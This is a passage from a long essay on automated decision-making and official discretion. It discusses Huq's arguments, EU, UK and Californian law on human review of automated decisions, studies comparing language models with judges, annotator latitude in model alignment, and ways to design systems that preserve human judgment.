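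His evidence that reviewers add errors also fits Taylor's case poorly. He cites studies in which probation officers made a tool's forecasts of reoffending less accurate by overriding them. Taylor's official had the much easier job of checking whether a record was correct, which she could find out.

Huq also argues that if the law lists the relevant facts in advance, there is no point in offering an official any others. Under a bare 30-day deadline, for example, Anna would have to refuse Leila just as the program did. And if the software is missing a fact that matters, he thinks the agency should add it for everyone instead of correcting one claimant at a time. He suggests that individual corrections may delay the general repair. But they could also prompt it, as he partly allows when he calls them a possible way of detecting faults. Even if the agency repairs the program next year, that would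 be too late for Taylor, who needs housing this year.

A third group of arguments holds that the state should act for reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq answers that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a model does embody reasons, because its designers had to choose what to predict and from which data. That seems right about the reasons for having the model, but Leila wants to know why her hospital stay wasn't good cause, and the designers may never have considered that question.

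Huq sees some merit in the demand for individual treatment, despite the objection that everyone generalises. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which Huq's laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, he believes on those odds that the screen is blue, and a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen was actually another colour, Huq can put his mistake down to bad luck, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, perhaps poor eyesight. Her evidence would normally have changed with the colour of the screen, whereas the odds Huq relied on would have stayed the same.

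Huq thinks this matters when the state holds people responsible for what they have done. If the state punishes people based on probabilities, regardless of what they did, punishment no longer gives them a reason to behave. He sets the point aside because most government models predict the future, and because deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. But the model that gave Leila's claim a 0.6 chance of being invalid is estimating facts that already exist, not predicting what she will do. It would give an honest claimant and a dishonest one the same score if their forms had the same entries. An honest claimant has reason to resent that, whatever its effect on deterrence.

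Finally, automation may harm people beyond the case at hand. It makes state power easier to use, which is alarming if that power is a drone strike. It can concentrate power in whoever holds the data, and it may stop the law from developing through new cases. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that individuals can fix them by each asking for a human decision. He finds privacy law's experience with individual consent discouraging.

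### A right to a better machine

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. It would also have to satisfy requirements of due process, privacy and equality, which he leaves for later work.

This would give Taylor a complaint only if the background check was a bad system, as it may well have been, and not if she was one of a good system's rare mistakes. Huq accepts this because he thinks an error doesn't by itself show that anyone was wronged. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, the prediction is true of 60% of the people who get 0.6. Huq uses the word more broadly, but the narrow sense shows the difficulty. Leila's score could be perfectly calibrated even if her claim was among the 40% that were valid.

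She would also need some way to correct her own case, and a right to a sound system doesn't rule that out. The two rights protect against different things, and an agency could honour both if it could afford them.

Huq also thinks machines should not decide questions where there is nothing suitable to predict, or make decisions with an ethical component. Leila's claim seems to require such a decision, since it depends on whether thirteen days at home was too long for a sick woman to leave a form unfiled. So Huq would probably send her claim to a person too, but only because a machine is unsuited to the decision. That gives her no right to insist on a person if the agency disagrees.

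### Someone who could be in her place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment even though they assume that machines will eventually outperform people. They argue that in a democracy, the person who judges should be someone who could stand in the place of the person judged, so machines shouldn't serve as jurors until they can also be defendants. A human juror who convicts a man knows that she could one day be the defendant and he could be on the jury. For Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, this is part of what makes a verdict an act of self-government among equals.

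Their main example is the jury, the closest thing American law has to a right to a human decision. Huq himself thinks the Sixth Amendment would probably stop a machine from deciding guilt, but he doesn't think that settles the moral question.

The argument is harder to apply to officials. A magistrate on a good salary can in theory be arrested, but she is unlikely ever to sit in jail because she can't raise $10,000. If a theoretical possibility is enough, the people who wrote Leila's software also pass the test, since they could lose their jobs and claim the allowance. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could fairly reply that the programmers never judge Leila, but that implies that the ability to change places isn't sufficient. Carl could easily fall ill and miss a deadline, and he still refuses every late claim unread.

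The case for a right to a human decision is most persuasive when the decision assigns blame. When a court condemns someone, it claims to speak for a community that she belongs to, and a machine isn't a member of that community. An agency that calculates a housing allowance isn't blaming the applicant, unless it accuses her of fraud.

Respect is a broader ground for a right to a human decision. The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan argued in 1998 that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because it treats them as responsible equals who can answer for themselves. Huq admits that he may not have a complete response to this, saying only that he doesn't find it compelling that a state must involve each person in its deliberations to be legitimate. Error rates can't resolve this disagreement.

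People who appeal to accountability often quote a slide, said to come from a 1979 IBM training manual, according to which a computer can't be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. The premise is true, but the conclusion needs more support, because a minister or an agency head can answer for a program that decides a million cases. He is also a better person to blame for its faults than the junior officer who clicked "approve". But he can't explain why Leila's excuse failed, because nobody considered it. If the law entitles her to reasons about her own excuse, accountability does require someone, or something, to have weighed it.

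### What people consider fair

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) surveyed 1,598 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read about three kinds of public decision: where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each decision required estimating a probability, such as a refugee's chance of finding work.

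The researchers randomly varied who made the decision. One group read that a human analysed the material and decided alone. A second group read that an algorithm did everything and nobody could override it. In the third group's version, the human had the algorithm's estimate but always did her own analysis too. In the fourth group's version, she usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes analysed the material herself. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out.

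Full human analysis with an algorithm's help scored highest, averaging 5.20. The human alone averaged 4.89, the human who usually relied on the algorithm 4.84, and the algorithm alone 4.64. The difference between 4.89 and 4.84 could easily be due to chance. All four averages were above the midpoint of the scale, and the highest and lowest were only about half a point apart.

People preferred the combination partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Accuracy didn't explain why they disliked the algorithm alone, since they thought it about as accurate as a human but less fair. In policing, however, a human officer deciding alone was rated about as fair as the algorithm (4.51 against 4.50). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that police violence had reduced people's trust, although the experiment didn't test this. They also describe earlier studies with conflicting results. In one,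 students thought an algorithm fairer than a human committee for university admissions. In another, Black participants preferred traffic cameras to police officers after seeing a picture that suggested few of the local police were Black.

These ratings are useful because people may be more willing to accept the results of a procedure they think is fair. But the evidence for that link is disputed, and the participants were judging invented procedures and had nothing at stake.

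A larger survey wouldn't show whether Leila has a right. The participants rated an official who usually follows the algorithm about as fair as one who does all the work herself, which suggests that a government could win approval with very little human judgment. People can also approve of a procedure because they are wrong about how well it works, or because the harm falls on somebody else. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a model that was good at finding dangerous water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to having people choose where to dig, and it found far fewer dangerous pipes. The residents had a legitimate say in how the city dug up their streets, but their preference didn't make the remaining pipes safer.

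### What European law grants

European law has contained something like this right since 1978, when France prohibited courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea but had little practical effect. Today's version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

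There are three exceptions, which allow an organisation to automate the decision fully if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two, she can at least demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. Under the third, the authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect her, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A bank's customer therefore has a more definite guarantee than someone claiming a benefit under a statute that allows automation.

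Official guidance tries to stop organisations from getting round the word "solely" with a token reviewer by requiring meaningful review, though as Huq notes, nobody has made very clear how to test that. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA declined to explain the score in detail and argued that lenders make the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

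If Anna's agency bought its risk scores from a company and she nearly always followed them, the judgment would probably apply. How it applies when an agency produces its own scores is less certain. Either way, Article 22 protects against decisions made without a person and often provides a review afterwards, but it gives the reviewer no discretion beyond what the rest of the law allows.

The AI Act, a separate EU law of 2024, addresses the reviewer's role. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the role. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces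 or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

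Article 14 comes closer than the GDPR to protecting discretion, since it preserves the practical ability to depart from an output. But it doesn't entitle Leila to have anyone use that ability in her case, and it can't stop a manager from marking Anna down for using it. The Act also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover the program that subtracted two dates and refused Leila, though a predictive model at her agency would probably count as high-risk.

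### Britain and Wisconsin

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser provisions, which have been in force since February 2026. In most cases an organisation may now fully automate a significant decision, provided it tells the person and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention afterwards. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

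The old restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A program that read Leila's hospital letter and weighed her illness would be using health data, so the agency would need her explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest to let it decide alone. Oddly, the agency would need neither if the program ignored the letter and only counted to 41.

*State v. Loomis* is the only one of these laws that directly addresses discretion. Eric Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS scores denied him an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that a score could do this if it were the determinative factor. It told judges to use their own discretion and required them to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. This gives a defendant in Wisconsin a right to a judge who has her own reasons for the sentence. It is harder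 to establish whether he gets one, because a judge who was persuaded by the score can write down independent reasons afterwards.

### One dismissal in California

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a broader bill the year before, complaining that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new law covers only discipline and dismissal, so it does not help an applicant whom ten employers reject using the same screening software. The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, 2026, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

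Suppose a warehouse near Fresno uses software to analyse timecards. The software reports that Marisol, a packer, has missed eleven shifts in 90 days, labels her a chronic absentee and recommends firing her.

If the system sends her a dismissal letter and nobody looks at the case, the employer has relied solely on the system's output. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, prohibits this even if every absence was real and inexcusable, and to that extent it creates a right to a human decision.

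Now suppose her manager decides to dismiss her mainly because of the recommendation. This is primary reliance, which the law allows on conditions. The employer must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and that person may use personnel files, managers' evaluations, Marisol's own work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the employer can't use the output because the reviewer learns from the file that the worker was on protected leave.

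But the reviewer doesn't have to open the file. The statute also lets her corroborate the decision with the data the system used, so she could count eleven missed shifts on the timecards and stop there. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the reviewer has to bring her own evidence, but the enacted text is less strict. An earlier version of the bill, which the legislature considered in June, came closer to that rule. It required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Dismissing Marisol for taking protected leave would still be illegal under other laws, but she might have to sue to establish what the reviewer could have found in her file.

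Suppose instead that Marisol had no protected leave. The bus she takes to work stopped running, and she missed eleven shifts before she found a lift. She has worked there for nine years without trouble. The reviewer confirms that the output is accurate. A humane manager might give Marisol a warning, and SB 947 doesn't prevent that, but it doesn't require anyone to consider it. The reviewer has to check whether the output is sound, but not whether eleven absences are a good enough reason to dismiss this particular worker.

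After the dismissal, Marisol must receive a separate notice in plain language. It has to tell her that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a description of her own data that the system used. The notice doesn't have to explain why the employer chose dismissal over a warning.

Marisol's employer can avoid all of these duties by not relying "primarily" on the system. Her manager might say that he had noticed her absences himself and that the software only confirmed his view. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies" and expects that courts will have to settle the meaning. Once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily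 rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But an employer who claims not to have relied primarily on the system sends no notice, so Marisol may never learn that a system was involved. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also take employers to court.

SB 947 also has limited effect because Californian employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. If the reviewer finds the output misleading, the employer cannot use it. But SB 947 doesn't require anyone to check the manager's own judgment, so he may still dismiss Marisol because he doesn't like her, provided his motive isn't one that the law forbids.

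## Can an AI system exercise discretion itself?

SB 947 requires someone to check that Marisol missed eleven shifts, but it doesn't require anyone to consider whether a cancelled bus and nine good years call for a warning instead. Her employer could ask a large language model, which might well write a sensible letter recommending one. But a sensible result isn't enough to show that the model exercised discretion, since flipping Emil's coin also gives the right result in some cases.

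McCann argues that no algorithm can exercise discretion. Given the same input, an algorithm either always gives the same output or varies by chance. An agency that lets a fixed-output algorithm make a discretionary decision is fettering its discretion, and chance variation is no better than a coin toss. McCann distinguishes chance variation from the variation among a group of officials, which may look the same from outside, because officials can refine their criteria as they go, whereas an algorithm sorts cases along boundaries that somebody set beforehand.

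McCann also thinks that discretion requires human commitment, and writes that "an algorithm does not cry; an algorithm does not die". The idea of commitment comes from the legal scholar Robert Cover, who wrote that legal interpretation "takes place in a field of pain and death". On this view, an official who decides what "good cause" means also commits herself to what then happens to the claimant.

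All this is convincing about the program that subtracted Leila's dates and got 41, but less so about language models, which McCann's article, published in January 2023, doesn't discuss. Anna's brain may also be deterministic, or partly random, and few people think this settles whether she can exercise discretion. Carl fetters his discretion because nothing in a letter could change his answer, not because his answer is predictable. A language model with randomness switched off will give the same reply to the same letter every time, but a letter about something its designers never thought of can still change the reply. That is fairly close to what the House of Lords required of the Board of Trade, which could keep its policy as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

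McCann's point about refining criteria is harder to answer. Dora may think about Omar's case on the way home and decide the next one differently. A language model usually doesn't change as it works through claims, so the five-hundredth claimant gets the same model as the first. The agency can add past decisions to the model's instructions or have it retrained, but then people decide when the criteria change.

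McCann cites H. L. A. Hart's distinction between discretion as the authority to choose and discretion as a kind of wisdom in choosing. The wise, generous caseworker whom nobody could overrule had both, but his power over Leila was still arbitrary because he answered to nobody. So discretion in public office requires sensitivity to reasons, authority conferred by someone entitled to confer it, and answerability for the result. An AI system could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

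### A war criminal and a car crash

Two experiments compare language models' sensitivity to reasons with that of judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. It was a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote for Posner and Saran and that they lightly edited.

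Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent didn't. GPT-4o did the opposite, as had law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to get GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else.

The appeal depended on a point of law, to which the defendant's likeability was irrelevant, so the results don't show that the judges exercised discretion and the model couldn't. A judge who lets likeability sway her is behaving more like Bram, who refused Leila because she had been short with him, than like Anna. A better test of discretion would use a case where the law requires the judge to weigh hardship, and check whether hardship affects the model's decision.

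The original experiment also suggests where the model's formalism comes from. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran it, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016) that the judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's character. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that AI systems learn the "official story" of the law from judicial opinions, without access to what really moved the judges. If judges leave sympathy out of their opinions, a model trained on those opinions has little chance to learn how sympathy affects their decisions.

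Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. The judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies to a car accident in which a driver's passenger, a friend, is hurt. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard, according to the legal blog Lawtee in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* Judges told they sat in Wyoming had to apply a rule, which selects the law of the place of the accident, while those told they sat in South Dakota had to apply a standard, which selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, and the judges did so in 52% of cases.

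A coin toss between the two states would be right half the time. With only 61 judges, luck could move the figure by about 12 percentage points either way, so the judges may have done somewhat better than a coin toss or no better. Federal judges also have clerks to help with technical questions like this one, but didn't have them here.

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did. But they add that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion that the standard gives her. South Dakota's standard, for example, requires her to weigh factors such as where the parties live and where the accident happened, and she might have a decent reason to weigh them in an unusual way.

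Discretion can't explain why judges in Wyoming departed from the law, because the rule there leaves them nothing to weigh. If discretion explained most of the departures overall, they should have been much more common under the standard. The judges did follow the law more often under the rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, the experiment was too small to settle the matter. With about 30 judges in each state, the gap would have had to be roughly 25 percentage points to be significant.

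Gemini 3 Pro, another recent model, also made no errors under either the rule or the standard, but some other models departed from the law. Posner and Saran leave open whether perfect obedience to the law makes a judge better or worse. In his lecture, Posner recalled that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

GPT-5 may have scored perfectly in South Dakota because it weighed the connections well, or because it treated the standard as a rule. The score doesn't show which, since the scoring allowed only one correct answer in each version of the case. The question of Leila's thirteen days at home has at least two permissible answers, so the perfect score is weak evidence about how a model would handle her claim.

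### When the wording changes the answer

American judges have begun to consult language models about words with no settled meaning. In 2024 the appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether James Snell's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom asked chatbots and found their answers helpful, though the outcome of the case didn't depend on them. Later that year, in the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, he asked three models for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". He repeated the question several times and consistently got the answer that the phrase requires tangible force, which matched the dictionaries and his own view.

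*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026), however, re-examined examples published by supporters of this method and found the results "brittle and frequently arbitrary". Small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of the question changed the output, and often changed which side would have won the case. The paper compares a single query to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

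This seems to conflict with GPT-5's flawless record on the car accident. The difference may be partly because some of the unstable examples used older models. But the questions also differed, since a careful student could work out the answer to the car accident from the doctrine, while a question about the meaning of a vague word in a contract often has no such answer. If that is the reason, language models are most reliable in the cases that leave the least room for discretion.

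Switching off the randomness doesn't solve this problem, because a letter that says the same thing in slightly different words may still get a different reply. So a system can be deterministic and still arbitrary, a possibility that McCann's choice between fixed and random output leaves out.

Averaging makes the answers more consistent but no better. Suppose Leila's agency rewords her letter in 101 trivial ways, each version has a 60% chance of acceptance, and the agency goes with the majority. It will accept her claim about 98% of the time, but it will know no more about whether thirteen days at home was too long. Grimmelman and colleagues make this point with the example of a survey that asks people who buy breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is, which measures only their opinions no matter how many people answer.

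People's judgments are unstable too. The psychologist Andy Wills cites research showing that the order of the evidence can affect how judges and other legal professionals assess a criminal case. But the model is easier to test than Anna, who would notice if she saw five versions of one letter. The agency can submit Leila's letter with discharge dates of day 12, day 28 and day 40, and check that the recommendation changes. It can also change her name or reorder the paragraphs, and check that the recommendation stays the same. However, these tests cover only the reasons somebody thought of in advance, and discretion exists largely to deal with reasons nobody anticipated.

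Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that passing such tests would never be enough. Even if an AI system could predict exactly what a good judge would decide, its output would come from correlations among features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than from the kind of reasons that make a judicial decision valid.

That is more than courts can verify about people. Appeal judges see only the written reasons, and in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment those reasons omitted what had apparently swayed the decision. If an official's decisions change when relevant facts change and stay the same when only irrelevant facts do, an agency has most of the evidence it can get that the official is sensitive to reasons. A language model's outputs could provide the same evidence. But given the work of Grimmelman and colleagues, it would be rash to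 assume that a model passes this test before anyone has run it on the agency's own kind of case.

### Which principle wins?

Training strongly affects how a model weighs competing reasons. Developers ask people, or other models, to choose the better of two possible answers, then adjust the model towards the preferred ones. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the latitude these annotators have "alignment discretion". In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. One answer lists frightening illnesses, another recommends seeing a doctor, and a third recommends relaxing and getting some sleep. Which answer an annotator prefers depends on whether they put accuracy, referral to experts or reducing anxiety first.

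To measure this latitude, Buyl and colleagues ask which of two answers each principle on a list favours. The principles are in conflict if at least two of them favour different answers, so the annotator has to choose between principles. They are indifferent if none favours either answer, and then they give her no guidance at all. If at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, there is a consensus. Buyl and colleagues think that a consensus leaves no room for discretion, so they define an annotator's arbitrariness as

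(consensus pairs where she picks the disfavoured answer) / (consensus pairs where she states a preference).

They applied this to two public collections of human judgments, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, using a list of 21 principles. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of the pairs. Human annotators went against a consensus of the principles 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in Peking University's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% and 6.9% of the time, and a small Llama model 66.1% and 48.2%. Picking answers at random would have given about 50%.

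The human figures probably overstate how arbitrary the annotators were. Neither collection came with a complete list of principles, so Buyl and colleagues borrowed one from another project, which the annotators hadn't used. Some annotators may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list, as Anna did when her menu had no entry for a hospital stay. GPT-4o scored below 1%, but its choices were compared with its own judgments of what the principles favoured, so the score mostly reflects its consistency with itself.

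Conflicts between principles reveal more about discretion. If two principles conflict in 100 pairs and an annotator sides with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in 80 of them, "avoid harm" has a supremacy of 0.8 over "be helpful". Buyl and colleagues combine these figures into a ranking of principles for each annotator, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. They found that reward models, which developers train to predict annotators' preferences, could rank the principles much as people did. Language models trained using those reward models did not reliably adopt the same ranking, and the rankings of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differed considerably from the human one. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) concludes from this that the principles a developer writes down may differ from the ones it enforces in practice.

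AI developers now openly ask their models to use judgment. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to laying down strict rules, though it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranking instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules override the instructions of the business that deploys the model, and those override the user's, but the model is meant to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. In the terms used for Leila's deadline, both documents combine a few rules with many standards. This improves on the older method Buyl and colleagues describe, in which Anthropic's training process picked one principle for each comparison and so never weighed principles against each other within a comparison.

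Neither document specifies how a model should weigh a sick claimant's excuse against the risk of fraud. An agency can write its own instructions on this, but in cases they don't cover, the result will depend on priorities the model acquired from annotators who had never heard of the housing allowance. A human officer also has priorities the agency didn't choose, but the agency can at least interview her, and it employs other officers, so her priorities don't decide every case.

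### Who may hand over the decision?

Even a model with excellent judgment about late claims would need authority to decide them. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, raise this objection to judges who use language models to find the ordinary meaning of a legal text. Supporters say that the models reduce judges' discretion. Pruss and Allen reply that the discretion mostly moves to the judge's choice of model, the wording of the prompt and how much context to include.

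Pruss and Allen illustrate this with a sign that says "no vehicles in the park". Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT how many people would call a bicycle or an ambulance a vehicle, and tried different prompts until the answers resembled those in an earlier survey of 2,800 people. Pruss and Allen object that this doesn't investigate meaning, because Engel and McAdams chose the result they regarded as correct and adjusted the question to reproduce it. They expect judges to shop for convenient models, as some already shop for dictionaries. If every judge had to use the same model and prompt, rulings might become more consistent, but engineers would be making the choices. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, similarly says that choosing a model is an exercise of legal judgment. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, and so has no obvious motive to exaggerate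 the problem.

Pruss and Allen's more serious objection applies even if the model's answer is right. They argue that a judge who lets a model settle her case gives up her own discretion and breaks her duty to decide, just as she would by flipping a coin. They would let her ask a model what "vehicle" means, as she might consult a dictionary, but would never let her ask it whether the parent with the pushchair broke the rule.

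This is a strong objection to the judge's conduct, but it doesn't show that a model can't decide. She would breach the same duty by handing the case to a brilliant colleague from another court. McCann cites a Canadian visa officer who erred by adopting a decision made by someone who had no authority to make it. Officials generally need statutory permission to delegate their decisions, and McCann regards delegating them to an algorithm without that permission as akin to fettering their discretion.

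So the authority requirement depends on the law, not on the model's abilities. If the legislature made a model the decision-maker on good cause, Leila's officers would no longer be shirking by leaving her claim to it. (In countries with a written constitution, a court might strike the law down, most likely if the law replaced judges.) McCann would still oppose such a law wherever the decision calls for discretion, but that objection is based on the model's lack of judgment and commitment.

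Private parties can confer authority on an AI system more easily. The American Arbitration Association has developed a platform that uses an AI system to resolve disputes, and Posner thinks such systems may catch on in private arbitration before they reach the courts. Two companies that want a quick, cheap answer can agree to be bound by the system's decision. Marisol's consent to such an arrangement would mean less if she had to give it to get her job, and Leila never agreed to anything.

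Even with a clear statute, it would be hard to say exactly what the legislature had authorised. Suppose it approves a model in January, the supplier updates the model in March, and in April an agency employee adds an instruction to treat hospital stays strictly. Each change could alter what counts as good cause for every claimant, and the legislature gave neither the supplier nor the employee the power to do that. By contrast, when Dora replaces Anna, everyone knows that a different person is deciding, and the law governs how she was appointed.

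### Somebody to argue with

In Posner's experiments, the models appeared to follow the law more closely than the judges did, but he still doesn't want a model to decide close cases. In his lecture he asked for "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He gave several reasons for doubting that AI will replace judges. One is that a model can give plausible reasons for a decision, but it may be unclear whether they led to it. Another is that judges are part of a complicated institution and respond to other courts and to political and social pressure.

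Answerability involves explaining a decision to someone who can overturn it and bearing some consequence if the decision was bad. A model can help with the explaining by generating reasons for refusing Leila, replying to her objections, and handing the file to a tribunal that can reverse the result. But Grimmelman and colleagues warn that fluent legal prose is no longer evidence that a person has done the reasoning. If Leila asks why thirteen days was too long, the model will compose an explanation on the spot, and it might have composed an equally good one for accepting her claim.

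Dora could also invent her reasons afterwards, but she is answerable because others can hold her to them. If her next decision doesn't fit the reasons she gave Omar, a superior can ask her to explain the difference, and she has to give an answer she is willing to apply in later cases. An agency could imitate this by storing the model's earlier reasons and checking new decisions against them. That would make the model more consistent, but the people who maintain the store would be the ones enforcing that consistency.

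Facing consequences is harder for an AI system to imitate. An agency can dismiss Bram, and losing his job would matter to him. It can also withdraw or retrain a model, which may prevent the next bad decision more reliably than a reprimand would, but nobody has good evidence that this matters to the model in the same way. McCann's demand for human commitment is most plausible here, though it is too strong if it requires an official to feel the claimant's pain. Carl feels nothing for the people whose letters he leaves unopened, but he is still answerable for ignoring them. He can be answerable without being at risk of losing his own home, although Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's idea of role reversal might suggest otherwise. It is enough that someone can demand an explanation from him and make him face the consequences if he has none.

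For now, a person has to answer for the decision. The head of the agency can answer for the model's overall record, as she could for any other program. But she can answer for the judgment that thirteen days was too long only if she has considered Leila's case herself and adopted the model's reasons as her own. In that case, she has exercised the discretion and the model has advised her. Otherwise, the decision may still be sensible, but when Leila appeals, nobody at the hearing will be able to say that they made it.

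## How can a decision system be built so that discretion survives?

If an official is to take responsibility for the decision at Leila's appeal, the agency has to make that possible before she files. An officer needs the legal power to excuse her, and her claim has to reach him. He also needs time to read her letter and some assurance that disagreeing with the software won't damage his career. Most proposals for protecting discretion meet only one of these needs, so an agency would have to combine several.

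### A power and a way to reach it

A hardship clause lets officials soften a rule when applying it would do somebody disproportionate harm. Better training and screens can't replace it, because they don't give officials the legal authority to depart from a rule. The Dutch benefits affair showed how much damage officials can do when they merely believe they lack this authority.

Leila's good-cause clause is narrower than a hardship clause, since it covers only the reason she was late. A man who forgot the deadline has no good cause, but he may be about to lose his flat, and only a hardship clause would let Anna consider that. However, a hardship clause makes decisions less predictable. Anna and Dora will disagree about what counts as hardship, at least until the agency publishes some examples, and every late claimant will have a reason to plead it.

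A clause has no effect by itself if a program calculates how late each claim is and issues the refusals, so the agency also has to send some claims to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves every decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in for exceptions. The second arrangement takes much less staff time. If each claim takes an officer 20 minutes, reviewing 80 of 1,000 late claims takes about 27 hours, while reviewing all 1,000 would take about 333.

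The hard part is choosing the 80. Software can pick out claims with scores close to the threshold, or with entries that rarely occur together. But Leila's form and the form of the woman who fled her husband each show two ordinary dates. Their claims are unusual only because of facts the form didn't ask for, so software can't use those facts to pick them out.

Claimants can supply those facts if somebody asks. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that a patient or clinician should always be able to have a professional review the output before anyone acts on it. Health institutions would check for this option before buying a system. The proposal is untested, but offering review before the decision takes effect is worth copying. Leila's agency could hold each refusal for ten days and ask the claimant whether the form left out anything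 that mattered. Any answer would send the claim to Anna. She would have to read many answers that couldn't change the decision, and some people would never reply. Still, a sick person can answer one question more easily than draft an appeal, so this approach reduces Binns's worry that human attention goes to those who are good at objecting.

### Anna's first answer

Once a claim reaches Anna, the agency can protect her judgment by hiding the software's recommendation until she enters a provisional answer. This worked in the experiment with meal ingredients, but the Colorado child protection trial, which involved real families, didn't test it.

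Provisional answers also leave a useful record. Suppose Anna handles 400 claims in a month. Her provisional answers differ from the software's recommendations on 40 of them, and after seeing the recommendations she changes 38 of those answers to match. Records of only her final answers would show that she agreed with the software 99.5% of the time, and her managers might conclude that it hardly ever makes a mistake. The provisional answers show that she initially disagreed on one claim in ten, and the agency can investigate some of the 38 to find out who was right.

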